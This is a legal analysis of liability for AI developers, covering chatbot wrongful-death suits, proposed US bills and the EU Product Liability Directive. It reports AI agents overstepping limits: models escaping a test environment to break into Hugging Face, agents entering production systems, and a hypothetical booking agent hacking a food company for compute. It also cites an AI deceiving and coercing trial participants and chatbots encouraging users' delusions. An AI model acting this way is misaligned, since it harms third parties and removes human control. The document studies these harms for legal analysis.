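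Plaintiffs may be able to use a developer's later improvements against it. California generally bars such evidence as proof of negligence but allows it in strict liability cases. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and the Raines could argue that the company could have offered them earlier. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence for both kinds of claim because they don't want to discourage repairs. California's Supreme Court reasoned in 1974 that a mass manufacturer would make the repair anyway to avoid being sued again. That reasoning seems right for a widely reported danger, but less certain for one that only the developer knows about.

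A safer design will be harder to define when the danger comes from knowledge with many legitimate uses. Refusing every question about pathogens would make a model less likely to help a terrorist but also less useful to a hospital. A jury would have to weigh those effects, possibly with little evidence of how often either occurs.

### Causation: the user's own decision

The plaintiff must show that the injury would probably not have happened without the developer's conduct or the defect, and that the connection is close enough for liability. Traditionally, courts often treated a suicide or a deliberate crime as an independent act that broke this connection. The main exceptions cover acts the defendant should have foreseen, and some suicides in which the defendant's conduct left the victim unable to control the impulse.

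OpenAI made this kind of argument when it answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years and had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards, and that ChatGPT had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help. His parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did.

Chat records give these plaintiffs better evidence than most people have about what influenced someone before their death. But the records can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. A jury would have to infer that from his history, his writing and expert testimony.

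One conversation history can also raise several questions about causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly supported his belief that she was spying on him. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a state case over her death and a federal case over his. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against Adams was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged Soelberg's suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His decision concerned only the timing of the two cases, not whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

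Some plaintiffs argue that the chatbot influenced the user's decision, which supposedly breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm. In a lawsuit covered by Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, ChatGPT allegedly fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband before giving her a plan to murder him. If a jury believed that, OpenAI would find it harder to present her as an independent criminal who happened to use its product.

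Statistics can help a plaintiff prove causation, but they are hard to reconcile with the usual standard of proof. If using a chatbot multiplies a vulnerable person's risk of suicide by *r*, then in a simple model the chatbot caused (*r* − 1)/*r* of the suicides among those users. A civil plaintiff must prove that causation is more likely than not, so if she relies on the statistics alone, *r* must be greater than 2.

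If the suicide rate among a chatbot's users is 1.5 times what it would have been without the chatbot, the chatbot caused a third of the deaths, but none of the families could win on that evidence. If the rate is three times as high, the chatbot caused two thirds of the deaths, and every family could win, including those whose relatives would have died anyway. A developer could therefore pay for none of the harm it caused, or for more than it caused. Individual chat records could correct some of these errors. Nobody yet has a reliable estimate of this ratio.

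Proof could be even harder after a large cyberattack. The attacker might use several models, combine their advice with information from ordinary web pages, and delete the records. Each developer could then argue that the attack would have succeeded without its model. Causation is simpler if a model acts without instructions from an attacker, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face breach, because no outsider's decision comes between the developer's conduct and the harm.

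### Damages, and contracts that move the bill

Courts can award money for medical costs, lost earnings, pain and damaged property. If someone dies, relatives can usually claim for lost financial support and often for the loss of the relationship. But people who suffer only financial loss usually can't recover it from a stranger whose carelessness caused it. If a cyberattack closed a port, the owner of a damaged crane might have a claim, while hundreds of businesses that only lost sales would probably have none. The developer would then pay for only part of the harm, even if it could afford to pay for all of it.

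Plaintiffs can also collect damages only if the defendant has money left. Bot Mutiny's *The Dark Side of AI, With Receipts*, a website that collects allegations against AI companies, lists a report that Character.AI is in bankruptcy. If the report is correct, people with new claims against the company would have to compete with its other creditors, although they might still be able to sue Google.

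When one company builds an app on another's model, the contract between them can cap what the deployer may claim from the developer. It can also require the deployer to reimburse the developer if an injured person sues. An injured person who isn't a party to the contract can still sue both companies. But the contract may leave the deployer paying for a flaw it couldn't detect, which would weaken the developer's incentive to fix it.

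The developer may also argue that it supplied only a component. A company that sells steel isn't normally liable for a badly designed ladder unless the steel was defective or the company took a substantial part in designing the ladder. Conway allowed claims against Google to continue partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI. A developer that helps a hospital adapt its model for patients would be in a weaker position than one that only sells access to the model.

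OpenAI cited its terms of use in *Raine* to argue that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Courts are reluctant to let companies use standard terms to escape liability for physical injuries caused by defective products. The misuse argument is also weaker if the misuse was predictable, as it was for a teenager using a popular chatbot.

Lawsuits by states avoid some of these difficulties. Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making false claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). To win on that charge, a state has to show that OpenAI misled consumers, but generally not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Iowa also brought a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is closer to the risks that concern safety researchers.

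Four advocacy groups are suing to stop dangerous conduct before it injures anyone. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups cite several incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. They want a court order rather than damages, so they don't need a victim with costly injuries. But California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property of their own, and the defendants will probably dispute that the groups have.

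### Section 230: whose words are they?

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on a forum, the target can usually sue the user but not the forum.

The defence is much weaker for a chatbot, because it writes its own replies. The statute defines the provider of information to include anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing it. A developer could answer that the model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* presents the issue as whether this process is authorship or synthesis. The developer's argument is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it encourages a particular teenager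 to hide his plans from his parents.

Developers have been reluctant to test Section 230 as a defence. A radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement, and OpenAI won in 2025 under ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* notes that the company chose not to invoke Section 230, and suggests that it didn't want to risk an unfavourable precedent. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment instead when it tried to have Garcia's claims dismissed. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many of the early chatbot disputes don't depend on Section 230. Defendants have seldom asked courts to rule on the defence, so it would be wrong to say that courts have generally rejected it.

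Plaintiffs have also based claims on a product's design. Snapchat once had a filter that showed a user's speed, and three young men died in a crash after one of them used it at more than 100 miles an hour. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't block their parents' claim, because the parents were suing over the filter, not over anything a user had posted. Families suing OpenAI can make the same argument about ChatGPT's memory feature or age checks, even if a court decides that some of ChatGPT's words came from others.

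### The First Amendment: is a chatbot's reply speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, and courts apply it to damages as well as fines. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech. She left that question open, and the case settled before she decided it.

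There are reasonable arguments for and against protecting a model's output as speech. People can learn from an answer about politics or medicine whoever composed it, and liability could lead a developer to suppress useful answers. But no one at the company chose the particular sentence, so it's less clear whose expression the court would be protecting.

A First Amendment defence may fail even if the output is speech. A Maryland killer followed a manual called *Hit Man* to murder three people, and in 1997 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment didn't protect the publisher from a claim that it had assisted the murders. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI will not concede that, so the precedent helps plaintiffs in the Florida State University cases less. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In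 Shooting Suit* reports that the parties in one of those cases are now arguing over the First Amendment.

Social media litigation is the nearest guide to how courts might treat claims against AI developers. After a trial over social media addiction, a court denied Meta's request to overturn the result and distinguished between harm caused by a platform's design features and harm caused by its content. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that Meta expects to win on appeal, so the distinction may not last.

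The distinction between a product's design and its content is harder to apply to chatbots. A social media company can stop sending notifications at night without changing anyone's posts, but making a chatbot less sycophantic changes what the chatbot writes. Claims about age checks, parental alerts or passing a suicidal user to a human should therefore be safer from a First Amendment defence than claims about the chatbot's tone.

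### What the lawsuits have made public

Lawsuits have so far revealed more about individual conversations than about developers' internal testing. Families often already have the conversations. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. If they can prove this, it would be important evidence of what the company could have known.

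Some complaints describe internal disputes. The plaintiffs in the seven November 2025 lawsuits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to Fortune (2025). Bernard and Hendrix write that the states' complaints draw on several whistleblowers. Whether or not these allegations are true, they show insiders supplying information before discovery has forced the company to produce any.

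Discovery takes time, and a court can interrupt it. The Raines opposed coordinating the cases, while OpenAI supported it. The February order paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. In the meantime, the parties still had to discuss existing discovery disputes, but they could not ask the court to compel more documents, which was the Raines' main way of enforcing a request.

Documents produced in discovery also don't automatically become public. The parties exchange them privately, often under a court order that protects trade secrets. Outsiders usually see a document only if someone files it in court or uses it at trial, and a judge can seal it even then. The Raines' lawyers might therefore learn how OpenAI tested GPT-4o without government officials or other families finding out.

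The clearest example of internal material coming out is a business dispute in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company over its move away from its non-profit origins. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How OpenAI may face a day of reckoning* (2026) describes how Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied partly on OpenAI president Greg Brockman's diary when she sent Musk's fraud claim to trial. In April 2026 she also closed a key hearing to the public, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026). Few injured people could afford to pursue a company as persistently as Musk.

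Settlement can end disclosure. Miller (2026) noted in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* that the two companies settled instead of following social media companies to trial. They did not publish the terms, and the case never reached a trial that might have exposed Character.AI's safety testing. By contrast, the 1998 tobacco settlement required tobacco companies to put millions of internal documents online. A Florida statute limits agreements that conceal a public hazard, but Garcia sued in federal court, where it is less clear that the statute applies.

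The lawsuits have probably contributed to product changes. OpenAI published a plan for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so it's impossible to say how much the lawsuits achieved alone.

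The states may make more information public than the families have. An attorney general can demand documents before suing and doesn't need the money that might lead a grieving family to settle confidentially. But the states, like the families, mostly accuse OpenAI of harming or misleading its users, so even a complete victory might reveal little about how the company tests whether its models can help build weapons or attack computer networks.

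## Bills and directives that would widen developers' liability

Most lawsuits so far concern people who used a chatbot or people whom a user hurt. In July 2026, AI models harmed outside organisations directly. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and how Anthropic's models got into the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations.

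It's unclear who should pay in such a case. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking statute covers only intentional acts, and that intent is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human and "no one could be liable under current law." Weil may be right about hacking law, but a victim who can show that the developer was careless could still sue for negligence.

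The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law instead of new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think this approach would work better. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough, and that few precedents settle how careful a developer has to be. Several members of Congress want to change that law.

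### Where each proposal stands

None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

In a 2025 statement from his office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Senator Josh Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the manufacturer. His bill with Senator Durbin is less hostile to business than this comparison suggests. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, traces part of the bill to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative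 group that drafts laws for state legislators.

Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages on 18 March 2026, according to Mondaq. Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Its liability provisions look much like the AI LEAD Act's. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg lists the same kinds of claim and almost the same harms, and says the draft would also create a duty of care for chatbots. The Fulcrum contrasts the draft with a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when someone else misuses their tools.

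On 30 September 2026 Hawley chaired a Senate hearing about AI agents that hack. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, but support on the panel was limited. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the other Republicans mostly stressed competition with China, while the Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards.

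Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that both can face criminal penalties for hacking. Murphy threatened developers with prison in the headline of his 1 October press release, which Targeted News Service carried. The release says the senators "announced" the bill, whereas Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced.

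Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a broader framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

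The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has written two model bills for state legislators, which have no legal force until a legislature adopts them. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat frontier models as products. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability for very large disasters. New Jersey legislators have a separate AI liability bill, A5607.

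The European Union is further ahead, having adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive, but it failed.

The table compares the EU directive with the three American proposals that have the most detailed liability rules.

| | AI LEAD Act | Institute's product liability bill | ARCH Act | Revised EU directive |
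|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Developer; sometimes the deployer | Developer, distributor and deployer, if each helped cause the harm | Frontier developers only | Manufacturer, including a software maker; importer if the maker is outside the EU |
| Which harms | Injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation, distress | Those that state product liability law covers | Disasters above set thresholds | Injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and data |
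| What the victim must prove | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect, and causation | Defect and causation | Causation, and that the total harm passed a threshold | Defect and causation, with some presumptions in the victim's favour |
| Who may sue | Individuals and attorneys general | Anyone who can sue under state product liability law | Any person harmed, and the attorney general | Individuals |
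| Can a contract block the victim's claim? | Mostly no | No | No | No |
| Evidence rules | No special rule | Developer keeps records for six years | No special rule | Court can order disclosure |

### How careless the developer must have been

The Hawley–Murphy bill appears to give victims the hardest case to prove, because recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, which is harder to show than negligence. A developer that never checked whether its model could hack could also have a better defence than one that checked, found that it could, and released it anyway. Stanciuc describes the bill as covering developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds closer to negligence. If the final text matches that description, failing to check might be enough for liability.

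The AI LEAD Act would let a victim hold a developer liable for designing a system carelessly, being careless about warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling or distributing it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Liability for such a defect would be strict, so the victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

A victim who sues over a design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable." As in the chatbot lawsuits, a reasonable alternative could be hard to show for a language model. It is also unclear when the requirement applies, because the rule uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" from the strict liability provision but cites the provision on careless design. A court could decide that strict liability claims don't need an alternative design, or that the drafters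 cited the wrong paragraph.

The bill's definition of "design" helps victims more. It covers "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would struggle to argue that hacking wasn't part of the design because nobody intended it. It also covers testing, so a developer could be liable for testing carelessly, which would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant. In some cases a court could infer a defect from the accident itself. For example, if an agent that was asked to compare hotel prices deleted a stranger's database, the victim might not have to identify what went wrong inside the model.

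The institute's product liability bill would leave the basic test of a defect to each state's existing law but set out factors for courts to consider. One is whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what the model was doing, so a stop button would count for little if the agent finished the damage before anyone could press it. Other factors include the developer's security and whether its testing was thorough and independent.

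Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. At the September hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. The ARCH Act would go further than the AI LEAD Act's version of strict liability because a victim wouldn't have to prove a defect. It would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting.

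### Thresholds for a catastrophe

The ARCH Act would apply if a developer's models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured or sickened at least 500, caused more than $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage could accumulate over any twelve months, and the deaths and injuries could come from several of the developer's models. A hundred separate suicides in a year could therefore qualify if the families could prove that the developer's chatbots caused them. By contrast, California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause.

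A developer whose models caused $990 million of property damage in a year would owe nothing under the ARCH Act, but at $1.01 billion it would owe the whole amount. This fixed threshold would give a developer near it a very strong reason to dispute each new claim. Below the threshold, victims could still bring ordinary negligence and product liability claims, but they would have to prove carelessness or a defect.

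Only property damage counts towards the ARCH Act's $1 billion minimum, so a cyberattack that cost shops $5 billion in lost sales but damaged no property would fall outside the Act unless it disrupted critical infrastructure. The AI LEAD Act has no minimum and, unlike most existing tort law, covers purely financial losses.

### Defences that remain

Both model bills rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. In its summary of the product liability bill, the institute says responsibility "rests with the companies behind it." The AI LEAD Act has no such rule, though its definition of design would have some of the same effect.

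Developers could still avoid some liability if someone else changed the model. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer wouldn't be strictly liable for harm that came solely from a major change it had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The institute's product liability bill is tougher on developers, who would have to prove that someone had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular job, wouldn't count, and neither would a change that the developer should have known its release would allow. Both model bills could therefore reach developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify.

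Following safety regulations wouldn't automatically protect a developer under either the AI LEAD Act or the product liability bill. Under the AI LEAD Act, breaking a safety regulation would automatically make a product defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. The Act would give developers a defence against claims that they failed to warn about "open and obvious" risks, but courts would presume that a risk isn't obvious to a user under 18.

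The First Amendment would still limit all of these proposals. The institute's product liability bill treats a model's outputs as part of the product, which would remove much of the uncertainty over whether a chatbot is more like a mushroom encyclopedia or a navigation chart. But a state can't override the Constitution or Section 230 by defining outputs as a product. Congress could amend Section 230, but the AI LEAD Act doesn't mention it. On speech, the act's findings say only that it works "without implicating expressive speech", a claim that judges wouldn't have to accept.

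### Contracts between companies

The AI LEAD Act would make it unlawful for developers to put waivers or unreasonable limits on liability in their contracts with deployers. It would also let a deployer that has to pay in the developer's place seek reimbursement from the developer. But it doesn't mention indemnity clauses that make the deployer reimburse the developer. A developer could argue that such a clause doesn't limit its liability to the victim, because it only determines who bears the cost afterwards. Both model bills would void such clauses.

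The model bills would also override clauses that choose where a user can bring a claim, and the ARCH Act explicitly includes arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Developers would probably challenge that part of the ARCH Act, perhaps successfully, because the Federal Arbitration Act displaces most state laws that single out arbitration clauses. Congress could restrict arbitration itself, and the AI LEAD Act arguably does so by forbidding terms that rule out "any forum or procedure."

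The AI LEAD Act would require a court to dismiss a deployer from a case if the developer was present and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could owe everything the developer would have owed. A clinic using a bankrupt company's model could be liable for a flaw it had no way to find. This would give deployers a good reason to ask about a developer's finances and safety record before choosing its model.

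### A company that never used the agent

Suppose a travel agency asks an AI agent to find cheap hotel rooms. The agent looks for extra computing power, breaks into the network of a frozen-food company and switches off its freezers. The company has never used the agent or dealt with its developer. It loses $2 million of food and $1 million in orders it can't fill. The travel agency has little money, so the company wants to sue the developer.

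**Under the AI LEAD Act, the company probably can't recover.** The bill gives the right to sue only to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, although its findings mention harm to businesses and its definition of a claimant includes corporations. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another federal statute meant only a human being, and a court would probably read the word the same way here. A state attorney general could sue, but the damages provision covers compensation "on behalf of individuals."

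This looks like a drafting mistake, because the title of the bill's main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer." If Congress corrected it, the company could win by proving that careless design or a dangerous defect caused its loss. It could also recover damages for the lost orders, because the bill covers financial harm. Without the correction, the company would have to sue under state law, which the bill mostly leaves in place.

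Under the institute's product liability bill, a company damaged by an AI agent's hacking would have a good chance of winning a suit against the developer. Most states already let bystanders sue over defective products, and the bill would establish that the model is a product and the developer is its manufacturer. The company would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage. It could argue that the agent lacked proper limits on its hacking, or that nobody could have noticed and stopped it in time. The developer couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

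The company would probably recover the $2 million for the food, as well as its losses from the lost orders, because they resulted from damage to its property. If the agent had only locked the company out of its ordering system, the loss would have been purely financial, and many states would deny recovery. The travel agency might share liability for the damage, but the company could collect the full amount from the developer and leave the developer and the agency to divide the cost.

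**Under the ARCH Act, the company recovers nothing unless many others also have losses.** Its $3 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold, and one food warehouse is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. But if the developer's agents ruined $2 million of food at each of 600 companies in a year, the property damage would total $1.2 billion. Each company could then recover by proving only that the model caused its loss and that the total had passed the threshold.

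The company might struggle to find out about the other 599. The developer would be best placed to count them, but the ARCH Act wouldn't require it to tell anyone. Some victims could settle for less, or not sue at all, without learning that strict liability applied.

The result also depends on whether the developer had released the model. The AI LEAD Act imposes strict liability only for a defect present at the time of "sale or distribution", so it wouldn't easily fit a model that escaped during internal tests, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach. State product liability law usually covers only products that have been sold or distributed, and the institute's product liability bill doesn't clearly change this. The ARCH Act would cover an unreleased model, but only after a catastrophe. The victim of a smaller accident during testing would probably have only an ordinary negligence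 claim.

Trahan's draft seems closer to what the frozen-food company needs, since it concerns harm that agents cause to third parties and doesn't depend on carelessness. The Hawley–Murphy bill also targets hacking, but the company might have to prove that the developer had been reckless.

### The European directives

The EU's previous product liability directive dates from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The revised directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product would therefore be much weaker in Europe. But the directive's preamble excludes pure information, such as the content of an e-book, so a court may have to decide whether dangerously wrong advice from a chatbot is bad information or evidence of defective software.

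Under the new rules, developers can be liable even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. The old rules still apply to products that reached the market by 9 December 2026, but an older model could come under the new rules if a later change was substantial enough to make it, in effect, a new product.

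The directive also helps people who can't see how a product works. Once a victim presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the request is necessary and proportionate. For example, the parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot could ask for its test results on conversations about suicide.

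If the manufacturer refuses to comply, the court must presume the product was defective. It must do the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the victim proves a defect and her injury is of a kind that defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

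Another presumption could matter more for AI. If a product is so complex that a victim would face excessive difficulty in proving her case even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. How much they help victims will depend on how judges interpret "excessive" and "likely", and the first decisions are probably years away.

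Manufacturers still aren't liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. This defence could be important for frontier AI, although member states can restrict it. It depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the manufacturer knew, so a developer couldn't use it for a defect it missed because it didn't run a well-known test.

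The frozen-food company would recover nothing under the directive, even if it were in France and the agent reached the market in 2027. Only individuals can claim, and property used exclusively for business isn't covered. The company would have to rely on national law, which usually means proving fault.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made that easier. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims by companies, without introducing strict liability. Courts could have ordered disclosure about AI systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under certain conditions, they could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. A travel agency's booking agent probably wouldn't have been high-risk, so the directive would have helped the frozen-food company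 less than a rejected job applicant.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the European Parliament and the member states. It said it would consider whether to propose something else. Critics of the directive had argued that the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Act already did enough. Axel Voss, the German politician who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that withdrawal would leave victims facing legal uncertainty and much more powerful companies.

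Some people suspected American pressure because US Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology regulation at an AI summit in Paris on the day of the announcement. The Commission denied any connection and said it wanted to cut red tape for Europe's benefit. Whatever the motive, the official reason is weaker than it sounds, because the Parliament and the member states had not begun negotiations.

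### Forcing disclosure or moving money

Most of these provisions determine who pays damages. Joint liability helps a victim collect the full amount, and a ban on indemnities stops the developer from passing the cost to a small customer. These provisions may make developers more careful, but they don't directly reveal what a developer knows.

The institute's product liability bill has the strongest disclosure rule among the American texts. A developer would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of a model's behaviour for at least six years after deploying or releasing the model. If the developer couldn't produce the relevant records in a lawsuit, the court could presume that they would have hurt its case.

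This rule might apply to a developer that never ran a test, because the developer would need records of its testing and a court could hold their absence against it. Ordinary penalties for destroying evidence don't apply in that case. A court could also hold missing records against a developer whose staff discussed dangerous results only in person. But the duty to keep records might begin too late to cover a model that causes harm during testing, since the model may not yet count as deployed or released.

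At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI safety group Apollo Research, recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He also called for mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. These evaluations would cover the testing period that the model bill may miss.

The EU's disclosure rule doesn't require a developer to create test results, but a developer that refuses to hand over existing ones could lose the case. This is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, because most European courts have nothing as broad as American discovery. However, the evidence goes to the court and the victim, and judges can take steps to protect trade secrets, so regulators and the public might never see it.

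The AI LEAD Act would not require developers to keep records. Its rule on warnings would give developers a reason to tell customers about dangers the developers knew of or should have foreseen. Those warnings would help a hospital choosing a model, but not a stranger harmed by an AI agent. The bill's restrictions on contract terms could make more information public. If users can sue in open court instead of going to private arbitration, journalists and other victims can at least read the complaint.

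The ARCH Act would mainly transfer money from developers to victims. It could reduce the information that comes out in lawsuits, because a victim who doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect has less reason to demand the developer's test results. Victims could add a negligence claim to get them, but a developer sure to be held liable would probably offer to settle first. A state that wanted both compensation and information could copy the six-year record-keeping rule from the institute's other bill.

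## Harms too large to compensate: punitive damages and compulsory insurance

The ARCH Act would make a developer liable for a catastrophe, but no statute can make a company pay money it doesn't have. A $1 trillion award would bankrupt almost any company and leave most victims with little. There might be no working court to order payment after a worse disaster, and nobody would be left to sue if humans went extinct.

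The threat of such an award is also too weak a deterrent. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. A cautious release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of property damage. A more profitable one has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the cautious release. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason, but under negligence the developer still can't lose more than its own assets, which may be a small fraction of the harm.

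### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Courts normally award punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts also use them to charge a developer for risking a catastrophe that didn't happen. Courts would do this when the developer causes a smaller harm that it can afford to pay for and that precautions against the catastrophe would also have prevented.

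His usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer couldn't have been sure when it released the system that the deception would stop at one trial.

In its simplest form, the punitive award is the expected uncompensable harm divided by the probability of the smaller harm. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is $10 million in expected harm, and a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss. If the smaller loss occurs, the developer pays $10 million in compensation and $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion in punitive damages. Before the release, a 1 per cent chance of paying $1 billion costs the developer $10 million on average, which equals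 the catastrophic risk it imposes on everyone else. A precaution that halves the risk of catastrophe therefore saves the developer an expected $5 million.

In his own worked example, Weil does not divide by the probability of the harm that triggers the award. He supposes that 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion, so he gives each participant $20 million in punitive damages. This charges the developer for the full risk only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance was 10 per cent, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the correct total award would be $20 billion.

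Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a fuller formula for the punitive damages, S, that one plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected uncompensable harm, CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. In the example of the $10 million loss, CT is 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000. If a single plaintiff suffers the whole loss, CP ÷ CT is 100 and S is $1 billion, as before. But Weil also says a jury can estimate CT from the harm the system actually did. That would make both CT and the award $10 million, so the developer would pay for only 1 per cent of the risk.

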